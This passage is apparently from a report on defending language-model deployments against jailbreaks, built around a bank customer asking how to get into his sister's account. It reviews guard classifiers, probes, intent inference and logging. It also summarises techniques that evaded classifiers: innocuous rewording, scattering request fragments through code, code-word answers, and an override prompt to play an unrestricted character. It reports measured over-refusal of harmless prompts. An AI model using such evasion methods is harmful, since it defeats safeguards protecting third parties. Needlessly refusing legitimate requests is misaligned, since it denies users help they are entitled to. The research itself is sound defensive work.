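Wang and colleagues also tested versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that check the model's answer instead of the prompt. These took longer because they have to wait for the model to finish writing. Their pass rates aren't comparable with those of the prompt checks. The rates are far lower, but they exactly match the attack success rates, so they evidently count a refusal by the model as a success for the guard.

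Wang and colleagues ranked the defences by averaging five measures: two of security, two of computing overhead and one of false positives. Prompt Guard came first because it has low overhead and seldom flags harmless prompts. But it missed nearly all the requests rewritten by TAP, so the ranking is a poor guide for a bank worried about such requests. GuardReasoner came last despite having the lowest attack success rate, because its reasoning makes it slow and it uses a lot of memory.

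More recent comparisons mostly come from developers testing their own products. *CourtGuard*, for example, reports an F1 score of 0.904 for its own guard and 0.056 for Google's ShieldGemma. A score that low suggests that ShieldGemma's training or threshold didn't suit the test, since a guard that was merely weak should do better. *UniGuard* converts other guards' labels to "safe" and "unsafe" so that it can score them all the same way, but this can penalise a guard for following a different policy.

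### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their written policy, which they call a constitution, lists forbidden and permitted categories of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes questions in every category and then answers them. They make altered copies of these examples, add attacks that a language model has written from descriptions of known jailbreaks, and mix in many ordinary messages.

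One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer. The answer classifier gives a new score after each token, predicting whether the finished answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through. In an automated test, only 1.17% of attacks obtained harmful information before the system cut off the answer.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Anthropic gave them ten questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method, depending on how many it got the model to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113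 reports showed a method that worked on all ten questions, though nine showed one that worked on more than six.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that strict will stop many attacks simply because it blocks so many requests of every kind, and it would make a chat assistant impossible to sell.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more lenient version to block chemical weapons content. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. But the 405 people hadn't attacked this version, so the results from human attackers and the small increase in refusals come from different systems.

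Many of the most successful reports relied on rewording a forbidden question until it sounded harmless, as Request B does. Sharma and colleagues attribute much of this success to their own grading. A vague question could produce a long, general answer that touched on many of the points the graders were looking for but had little practical use.

Another of their results supports this explanation. They ran a random sample of the attackers' prompts on a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% got an answer that met the standard. The rewording had apparently changed many of the questions too much. Ordinary safety training lowered the figure to 14%, a classifier on the prompt to 2%, and classifiers on both prompt and answer to 0.5%.

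The bank can't rely on a reworded question getting a less useful answer. A weapon may take dozens of exact technical steps, and a vague question is unlikely to produce them all. But getting into a banking app takes a few simple steps, which are the same however innocently the brother asks.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found two weaknesses in this design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, such as computer code, and the prompt classifier failed to detect it. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. Both methods also give the attacker a less accurate model. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

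To deal with this, they built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter classifier checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final system, a probe does this first check.

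A probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, and a single odd token can produce a very high logit. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the average is −3 and the score is 0.05. They use a similar moving average when the system is running.

The training labels cause a further difficulty, because they apply to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat harmless openings as suspicious. Training therefore gives the token at position t a weight that depends on its averaged logit:

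weight = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

The sum covers every token in the exchange that has an averaged logit. If there were only two such tokens, with logits of −3 and 3, they would get 0.2% and 99.8% of the weight. A low score on a harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two logits:

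final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, or a score of 0.33. The classifier can therefore correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because it only receives exchanges that the probe has flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

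In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
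| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute use is large and hard to dispute. The improvement in security is less certain because few vulnerabilities were found. If the 14 vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems had been spread at random across the queries to both, the newest would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

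Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in about 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants in the reward programme also failed to find one for the two-stage cascade, but expert attackers outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or about 500 refusals per million requests, with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But they measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older design, so most of the apparent improvement must come from something other than the new design, such as a different policy or threshold. The 0.05% includes refusals of any real attacks in the traffic, so the false positive rate is lower still.

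### Classifiers for biology and cyber requests in 2026

Classifiers now determine what the public can get from the strongest models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of the same model. Only vetted partners who defend critical software can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks that don't trigger its classifiers, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, on tasks that do. A biologist whose harmless question triggers a classifier may therefore get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

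Anthropic adjusts safeguards to what each model can do. According to the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, the model is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, so its safeguards are similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The rules for Claude Opus 5 make a finer distinction. According to NeuralTrust, a security firm, any user may ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. The classifiers block the same request for compiled programs, because people who have only the compiled version are more often attackers. As in Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports 85% fewer classifier triggers than with Fable 5. He attributes this partly to Anthropic's decision not to train Opus 5 for cyber work, which left less to guard against.

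OpenAI's layers of protection against cyber misuse include the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of abuse (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier that only decides whether a message concerns biology. A slower check then examines the messages that do. Rewording a request to hide its purpose won't get it past the fast classifier if the subject is still recognisable. But the slower check also has to process harmless biology messages, such as students' homework questions, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack.

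Neither company relies on classifiers alone. A risk report from Anthropic lists classifiers among the company's measures against chemical and biological weapons, along with offline monitoring, access controls and rewards for reporting weaknesses.

### Detectors that age

A guard goes out of date because its training data describe the attacks of a particular period. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests collected from February to December 2023. A detector was trained on the first month of data and then run without updates. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

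Retraining solved most of this without new human labels. Each week the detector labelled the latest messages, and Piet and colleagues used those labels to train its replacement. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining on human labels also gave 99.7%. The method works when jailbreaks change gradually, because the detector still recognises a slightly altered version and can learn from it before the next alteration appears.

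The data made this fairly easy. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates. Piet and colleagues drew these templates at random, weighted by popularity, and filled them with different forbidden questions. Many of each week's "new" jailbreaks therefore used a template that the detector had already processed. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to mislead it a little each week, much like poisoning a store of fingerprints.

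Because retraining fails on completely new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a prompt does. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, a program replaces the forbidden question with ten others, each about a different kind of harm, and runs the results on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the prompt probably contains a reusable jailbreak. This detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but it found some new attacks the retrained detector had missed. It would not help with Request B, which has no reusable part to extract.

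### Innocent requests that get blocked

Guards often flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the guard SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22.1% of a sample from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. WildGuard and GuardReasoner were among the best at stopping attacks, but they also had fairly high false-positive rates when they checked prompts.

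A guard with a low average refusal rate can still refuse one group of users often. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more for harmless chemistry questions than for traffic in general. If one request in 100 were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those requests, an overall increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean refusing 38% of them. That is the worst case, but it shows why a chemist might find a system unusable while its developers consider it accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason to let a second classifier make the final decision.

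Some professionals have legitimate reasons to make requests that are normally blocked. A system's owner may hire a security tester to break into it, and better training can't help a guard model distinguish her from an attacker who types the same words. NeuralTrust reports that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program checks who users are and then lifts the blocks for those it has vetted. The bank could do the same for someone who already holds legal authority over a relative's account.

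Even without a classifier, the main model can also refuse harmless requests. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, developers can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other.

In languages with little training data, guard models both let through harmful prompts and block harmless ones, but tests tend to measure only one of these errors. In Wang and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard let through all 315 of the forbidden Bengali prompts, and Llama Guard let through 95%. The practical damage was small, because Llama 3 gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of them even without a guard. The test had no harmless Bengali prompts, so it didn't measure how often a guard would block a Bengali-speaking customer's ordinary question.

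## Inferring what the user wants before answering

Intent inference adds a step before the assistant answers, in which a model writes down what the user wants. For Request B, it might write "The user wants to get into his sister's bank account". The assistant's reply then depends on both that sentence and the original message. A guard model, by comparison, might give Request B a score of 0.70 without stating what the brother wants.

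Staff can read the sentence and see whether the model understood the customer, which they can't do with a score. The assistant can also use the sentence to look for a permitted way to meet the same need. But the sentence takes time to write, and it can be wrong even when it reads well.

### Intention analysis

The simplest method needs no training. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) send the model two prompts for each message. The first tells it to identify the message's "essential intention", focusing on safety, ethics and legality, without answering yet. The second tells it to answer with that intention in mind and follow its safety rules. The researchers don't spell out those rules, because doing so raised the cost and helped little. A bank would probably have to spell out its rules, since a model's general training is unlikely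 to cover the bank's policy on relatives.

They tested the method on eight models. The mean attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.79% across the five models with weak built-in protections, and from 13.8% to 0.1% across the three with stronger ones. For all but one of the attack collections, they counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so an answer that apologised and then helped would also have counted as safe.

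The extra step raised the average time per answer on Vicuna-7B from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds, while SmoothLLM took 102.7. Merging the two prompts into one saved the extra time. On SAP200, a collection of disguised requests, the merged version protected Vicuna-13B as well as the original did, but on the weaker ChatGLM-6B the attack success rate was 39% with the merged version and 6% with the original.

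Zhang and colleagues say the method doesn't significantly reduce helpfulness, but on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Llama 3's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek's from 86.4% to 78.6%. Vicuna-13B's rose slightly.

It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from inferring the intention. Most of the models could name the aim of over 90% of the SAP200 prompts, yet without the defence they gave safe answers to only about 30%. Even with the defence, one model, MPT-30B, named the aim nearly every time but still gave harmful answers to 19.3% of the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with random tokens, the attack success rate on another collection of prompts still stayed below 10%. The two-step format and the safety reminders evidently provide much of the protection, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model inferred the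 intention correctly.

### Intent-FT

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) train a model to work out the user's aim before answering, a method they call Intent-FT (FT stands for fine-tuning). They started with 100 disguised forbidden requests, each paired with the plain request it disguised. A second model was given both versions and wrote the reasoning that leads from one to the other, ending with a statement of the main intent. It then wrote a safe reply. The training data also included 500 harmless instructions with similar reasoning, so that the trained model would state an aim for every message. The reasoning was not meant to contain an explicit verdict of "safe" or "harmful", because a wrong verdict could lead directly to a wrong refusal.

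The tests used different attacks from those that produced the training examples. PAIR rewords the whole request and was allowed up to 45 attempts per request. Adaptive Attack combines a handwritten template with a suffix that a program repeatedly adjusts, and DeepInception hides the request in a fixed story with several layers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention analysis | Intent-FT |
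|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| | Adaptive Attack | 90 | 17 | 7 |
| | DeepInception | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | PAIR | 99 | 89 | 22 |
| | Adaptive Attack | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| | DeepInception | 63 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | PAIR | 98 | 60 | 40 |
| | Adaptive Attack | 63 | 48 | 0 |
| | DeepInception | 86 | 0 | 0 |

Intention analysis completely stopped the fixed-story attack but did much worse against attackers who could keep trying. Intent-FT held up better, though the tests had limitations. An attack counted as successful only if another model gave the answer the maximum harm score of 10. Under PAIR, the mean score for GPT-4.1 mini with Intent-FT was 6.5, so the 60% of answers that counted as failed attacks still averaged about 4. Adaptive Attack was also at a disadvantage. It normally relies on the probability of the answer's opening words, which is no longer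 a useful signal when a model always opens with a stated aim. Yeo and colleagues had to use a cruder signal, the presence of refusal phrases. On GPT-4.1 mini, they compared Intent-FT with the one-prompt version of intention analysis, which takes less compute.

Intent-FT had little effect on ordinary ability, changing scores on three reasoning tests by between −4.8 and +1.9 points. Yeo and colleagues also tested for wrongful refusals, using 250 harmless instructions from XSTest, a collection of questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam. Intent-FT reduced these refusals on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, whereas intention analysis tended to increase them.

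In another experiment, they took PAIR prompts that had jailbroken untrained models and added the trained models' statements of the user's aim. GPT-4.1 mini then refused nearly all of them, though Qwen improved much less. So a correct statement of the aim can protect a model that was never trained to write one. This is unexpected given the results of Zhang and colleagues' test with random tokens.

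One of their examples shows how a model can misstate the user's intent. The prompt asks for steps to break into a company's network, supposedly for a novel by a gravely ill author. Under intention analysis, Qwen accepted this pretext, describing the aim as obtaining the steps within the context of a cyberpunk novel, and supplied them. With Intent-FT, it described the novel as a cover for a hacking guide, refused, and offered general advice on the plot instead.

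That was the right reply, but the text doesn't show that the novel was a pretext, since a real novelist could send the same message. The teacher had been told that each disguised request was an attempted jailbreak, and the harmless examples came from a general collection of reasoning problems. A model trained this way may learn to state a bad motive as fact whenever a request has a fictional setting.

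### Intention-aware input-output matching

Instructions in a message can derail a model's analysis of it. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt contained instructions to ignore earlier directions and play an unrestricted character. In the first step, the model was asked only to state the user's intention, but it included the forbidden post in its statement. It refused in the second step, after it had already written the post. A bank could prevent this leak by hiding the first step from customers, but the same kind of prompt could also make the model misstate the user's aim.

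Their own system, SENTINEL, doesn't ask the model to describe anything. It relies on the observation that a harmful answer tends to match the part of the prompt that contains the real request, however much other material surrounds it. The program cuts the prompt and the beginning of the answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens and computes an embedding for each. It gives each prompt window a weight p and each answer window a weight q, with each set of weights adding up to 1, and looks for the weights that minimise

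cost = Σ pᵢqⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) − α × (Σ pᵢpₖ d(xᵢ, xₖ) + Σ qⱼqₗ d(yⱼ, yₗ))

Here x stands for prompt windows, y for answer windows, and d for the squared distance between two embeddings. The first sum favours prompt windows close in meaning to the answer. On its own, it would put all the weight on the closest pair, so the terms in brackets favour a spread of meanings.

Suppose two prompt windows lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 from an answer window and 0.8 from each other. With α at 0.25, the value Chen and colleagues chose, putting all the weight on the closer window gives an objective value of 0.2. Splitting the weight evenly gives an average distance of 0.25, and subtracting α × 0.4 for the distance between the prompt windows lowers the objective value to 0.15. The program minimizes this value, so it keeps both windows.

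Each token then gets the average weight of the windows that contain it. The program deletes low-weight tokens at five thresholds, keeps the two versions that differ most, and scores each one using the model's activations, much as a probe does. The scoring needs sample harmful and harmless prompts but no examples of jailbreaks, so it was tested only on attack styles it had no examples of. The program checks the average score every 10 tokens, up to ten times, and stops the answer if the score is too high. It would therefore miss an answer that turned harmful only after the first 100 tokens.

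The table shows the effect on PAIR and on two kinds of harmless question, all in per cent. The borderline questions come from OR-Bench.

| Model | PAIR success, before and after | Ordinary questions refused | Borderline questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.00 → 2.33 | 0.93 → 3.05 | 15.76 → 34.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.33 → 1.66 | 0.77 → 3.09 | 7.44 → 29.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.00 → 2.00 | 0.53 → 1.59 | 1.73 → 24.66 |
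| Vicuna 7B | 67.33 → 7.33 | 0.53 → 2.05 | 5.34 → 20.76 |

A bank that receives a million ordinary requests would refuse roughly 11,000 to 23,000 more of them. Chen and colleagues rightly point out that most of the rival defences they tested refused borderline questions even more often, but the last column matters most for customers who ask about relatives' accounts.

SENTINEL's advantage over two-prompt intention analysis depends on the attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, SENTINEL let through 3.67% of PAIR attacks, compared with 5.00% for intention analysis. Against AutoDAN, whose long prompts often try to override other instructions, the rates were 0.33% and 9.33%. Chen and colleagues also attacked SENTINEL with full access to the model, training a suffix to hide the important words from the matching step. Success rates stayed below 7% because the answers either drifted off the subject or exposed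 the request again. The test covered only suffixes on one model, so it doesn't show how well SENTINEL would resist a person rewriting the whole request.

### One aim behind Requests A and B

A model that states the aim correctly can reduce Requests A, B and C to "get into the sister's account", so the bank only has to apply its rule to one statement. The customer who has lost his card wants to get into his own account, and the woman whose sister's card was misused wants to report a fraud. Embeddings placed both of their requests closer to Request A than Request B was, but the stated aims make them easy to tell apart from Request A.

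SENTINEL is less useful for Request B, which has no role-play or padding to delete. The verdict would therefore depend on how the model's activations represent a short, polite question.

The reduction also omits "without her knowing", the only evidence in Request A about whether the sister agreed. A better summary would record both the customer's aim and what the message says about her consent. In both requests, he wants to get into his sister's account. The summary of Request A would add that she is not to know, and the summary of Request B would note that the message doesn't say whether she consented. The bank's rule forbids explaining the steps in either case, but the information about consent affects what else the assistant should do.

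### How reliably models do this

If models looked past wording, they would treat paraphrases of a request the same way. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 models in *OpenSafeIntent*. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. On average, a model's answers were safe for all five ambiguous wordings in 53% of the sets and unsafe for all five in 21%. In the remaining 25%, whether the answer was safe seemed to depend on the wording.

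Some of those changes may be due to chance, since 15 of the models ran at default settings, which usually involve some randomness. The answers were also graded by a language model, whose harm scores on ambiguous prompts differed from people's ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 between people. The exact shares are uncertain, but the error would have to be large for the models to be consistent.

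Uppaal and colleagues then took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked that model what kind of reply was appropriate. Some models failed to identify the risk and chose an unrestricted answer. Others, notably GPT-5.4, often answered that the reply needed limits, although their original answers had not kept to them. As with MPT-30B, a model can fail to infer the purpose of a prompt, or infer it correctly and fail to act on it.

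Models also infer harmful intent where there is none. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Several models in that audit refused more of the plainly harmless questions in XSTest than of the borderline ones in OR-Bench, which suggests they were reacting to individual words.

Newer models are mostly past that stage. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a harder set. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of prompts, and Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4% before the model could finish answering, which better inference by the model would not prevent.

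### What the text cannot show

A message can show what information someone is asking for, but it is much weaker evidence of why they want it, whether they are entitled to it, or what they will do with it.

Motive is hard to infer because honest and dishonest people can write the same sentence. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) includes a survey question in which someone asks about common gaslighting tactics to check whether another person is using them on him. A manipulator could give the same explanation and use the same list. For this reason, OpenSafeIntent measures only whether a model responds properly to a stated purpose. Users would soon learn to claim a harmless purpose if models gave full help to everyone who stated one.

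Authority to act for someone else has to be checked against records. If the sister has given her brother power of attorney, the evidence is in a signed document and perhaps in the bank's files. Adding "she said I could" to Request B does not prove that she gave permission. The brother may also not have decided everything he will do with the access when he sends the message. He might log in to pay the rent and decide a week later to take some money for himself. Some purposes can be inferred only from several requests together.

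### Choosing a reply

The bank can reply to Request B in at least four ways. It can refuse, ask a question, give a partial answer, or require proof of authorisation.

A bare refusal follows the rule but treats an honest customer as a suspect. In the survey that included the gaslighting question, 66.3% of the 95 respondents said a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. This figure relies on memory and isn't an error rate per request, but it suggests that the experience is common. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that people who used language models for mental health support felt insulted or watched when a model wrongly treated them as a risk and refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a milder refusal that adds an explanation and a safer alternative.

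In *Beyond the Single Turn*, both users and mental health professionals wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing. For ambiguous requests, graders in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) similarly accept a clarifying question, but they count withholding help with the harmless reading as a wrongful refusal.

Whether a question helps depends on what it is about. "Do you need to pay a bill for her?" may reveal a need that the bank can meet without giving the brother access, but both brothers will say yes to "Has she agreed to this?" Models don't always ask about the user's aim. When *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) had models ask about a person's goals in planning tasks, where nobody had a reason to lie, fewer than 20% of Qwen's questions were purely about the goals.

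Leaving out the details doesn't make an answer safe. Uppaal and colleagues found that 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous prompts were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When the model changed the task into a safer one and answered that fully, 19% of answers were unsafe. A general account of how banks check identity over the telephone is a high-level answer, and a thief would find it useful. Explaining how the sister can authorise her brother is a full answer to a safer task.

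Only proof of authorisation adds evidence beyond what the brother types. The sister could confirm his authority through her own login, or he could present the power of attorney, and ordinary software or a member of staff would check either one outside the conversation. This doesn't reveal his motive, since people with legal authority sometimes steal from relatives, but the bank can limit what an authorised person may do and record what they do.

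### Judging the answer instead of the asker

If motive is so hard to establish, a developer might stop trying to infer it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes roughly this approach. Training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct and indirect help, so the model learns to help as much as it safely can without first deciding whether the user is good or bad. OpenAI reports that this improved safety on ambiguous requests and made answers more helpful, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3.

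The case for this approach is strong where one answer has to serve everyone who sends the same words. Suppose that a share m of the people who send Request B have no permission. Explaining the login steps does more good than harm only if

(1 − m) × benefit > m × harm

If m, the probability that the person asking is a thief, is 1%, giving the steps is worthwhile only if the harm of helping a thief is less than 99 times the benefit of helping an honest brother. The harm is probably greater than that, because the victim could lose their savings while an honest brother is spared little more than a phone call. The bank can therefore withhold the steps without accusing anyone.

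One reply is that m is also an estimate of intent, for a group instead of a person, and that the wording can change it. Adding "without her knowing" moves m close to 1. The approach can also fail in practice. Uppaal and colleagues say that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 this way, yet it still gave unsafe answers. The approach also doesn't help the hired security tester, who still has to prove who she is to get the answers she needs.

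The bank can avoid most of the difficulty with Request B by explaining how the sister can authorise someone, which is useful to an honest brother but almost useless to a thief. The same explanation would also be harmless as a reply to Request A. But a check that judged only the answer would count that exchange as a success, even though the customer has just told the bank that he wants to get into his sister's account without her knowledge.

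## Behavioural logging: what is recorded, for how long and who may read it

Suppose the man who typed Request A opens a new conversation an hour later and types Request B. Nothing in the new prompt connects the two messages, so the bank can connect them only if it keeps a behavioural log, a record of requests, answers, tool calls and decisions. The log will also hold a great deal about customers who have done nothing wrong, so the bank has to decide what to record, when to delete it and which staff may read it.

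### What an entry holds

An entry for Request B might look like this. The values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:32:07 |
| Account and session | Customer code 7F31, session 2, message 1 |
| Prompt | "My sister is away: what steps would open her banking app for her?" |
| Fingerprint | Embedding; similarity to stored Request A is 0.72 |
| Guard score | 0.70 |
| Aim, as inferred by a model | Get into sister's account; her consent not mentioned |
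| Versions | Policy 14, guard 3, model and settings of 1 October |
| Tool calls | Search of the bank's help pages, succeeded |
| Failed calls | None |
| Answer | Full text, explaining how the sister can authorise someone |
| Action taken | Limited answer, no alarm to staff |
| Delete full text on | 4 November 2026 |

The customer code and the time let staff notice repeated attempts. A search for code 7F31 would show that Request A was refused an hour earlier, which would make Request B look much worse. The fingerprint lets staff notice similar requests across accounts. If forty customers send near-copies of Request B in one afternoon, somebody may be sharing a script, and a program can detect the matches before staff read any of the messages.

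The answer and the version numbers help the bank reconstruct an incident. Suppose the sister reports on 26 October that £2,000 has gone. The bank will want to know whether its assistant explained how to log in, and asking the assistant the same question again won't settle that. OWASP points out that a model can answer the same input in different ways, so a record has to link the input to the output, the model version and the settings. It also recommends logging changes to models, prompts and filters. If the assistant starts giving out login steps the day after somebody edits its prompt, the log will show that the edit is a likely cause.

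Staff can also use the log to retrain the guard, but they need to know which policy version each decision was made under. A request that policy 13 allowed may be forbidden under policy 14, and a training set that mixes labels from the two will contain contradictions. To review a wrongful block, staff need the customer's actual words. If the guard refuses the man who wants to get into his own account without his card, staff can't tell from a stored confidence score of 0.93 that the refusal was a mistake.

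For an assistant that can act, OWASP suggests recording each tool's name, the arguments it received, whose authority the assistant was using and whether a person approved the step. It also suggests keeping the model's stated reasoning so that staff can compare the plan with what happened, but warns that this text is model output and may not match the computation behind it. The inferred aim in the table needs the same caution, because it is one model's guess about a customer but appears in his record as if it were a fact.

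These records are not much use as evidence if someone could have changed them, so OWASP recommends tamper-evident logging. A program computes a hash of the input, output and settings and signs it with a secret key. An independent service certifies the time, so that even the holder of the key can't backdate an entry. The signature exposes later changes, but it can't show that the entry was accurate when the program wrote it.

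### Why failed attempts are worth keeping

David C argues for logging because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls and failed calls between programs may reveal the attack at an early stage. He recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include all of the model's input and output.

Suppose an attacker emails the bank's assistant to try to make it transfer money. His first message produces a transfer request with no account number, and his second names a payee that the payment program refuses. Neither attempt costs the bank anything or appears in a log of completed transfers, but a log of failures would include both, perhaps days before an attempt succeeds. Staff need to know what normal failures look like, because a software update that renames one field can produce hundreds in a morning.

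This reasoning applies better to attacks on tools than to Request B, because an attacker who can't see the system has to experiment, while the brother may get what he wants the first time he asks a polite question.

Among OWASP's controls, the one on monitoring collects these signals and links each to a response the firm has chosen in advance. The responses range from logging alone, through slowing the user down or withdrawing some tools, to stopping the session. For an agent, OWASP says the stop should work at the infrastructure level, for example by revoking credentials, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

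Another control detects anomalous input, meaning messages that differ markedly from the usual ones, and needs no description of what an attack looks like. OWASP suggests running the detector on normal use and setting the threshold so that the number of false positives is tolerable, but concedes that unusual messages are often innocent and that attacks often look normal. Request B would not stand out among the messages a bank usually receives.

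The control on unwanted series of inputs needs a log most, because it examines many messages from the same source. Dozens of slightly altered versions of one request suggest that someone is searching for wording that works. OWASP advises comparing each message with others from a whole period, not just the previous one, because an attacker can alternate attempts with unrelated questions. Researchers and hired testers produce the same pattern for legitimate reasons, and an attacker can hide it by using several accounts.

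Limiting the rate of requests gives staff time to react to what they find. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about 167 hours at one request per minute. An attacker with 50 accounts could finish in a little over three hours, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open an account. Rate limiting also doesn't stop an attack that needs only one request.

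### What a log gives away

People tell a bank's assistant about illnesses, divorces and failing businesses, because these are often why they need help with money. Request B contains the news that a particular woman is away from home. She isn't part of the conversation and never agreed to have the bank record it.

Replacing the text with a fingerprint gives only limited privacy protection. Gill and colleagues built BinaryShield because neither hashes nor ordinary embeddings reliably hide the text. The replacement also leaves the customer code beside it in place. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data that a firm can link back to a person with a separate key is pseudonymous, and for that firm it is still personal data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a diagnostic feature that stores no prompts but briefly keeps hashes and estimated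 token counts. The document lists the feature as only a qualified match for a contract that forbids retention.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations with its most capable models by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled path, for example when an automated system has flagged something. A separate log, which the reviewers can't alter, records every access. A bank could copy this arrangement quite directly. Its fraud team may have a reason to read Request B, but the team that designs the chat window almost never does.

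### Keeping less

A bank that keeps every exchange in full can do everything described above. But it also has the most to lose in a break-in and the most difficulty justifying why it keeps old personal messages, such as a three-year-old one about somebody's divorce.

Deleting everything after 30 days removes most of that risk, but it can also remove evidence of incidents that are discovered late. If the sister checks her statements every other month, she may report the theft after the entry for Request B has been deleted. OWASP recommends a "forensic hold", which suspends routine deletion of records relevant to an incident, but someone has to know about the incident before the records expire.

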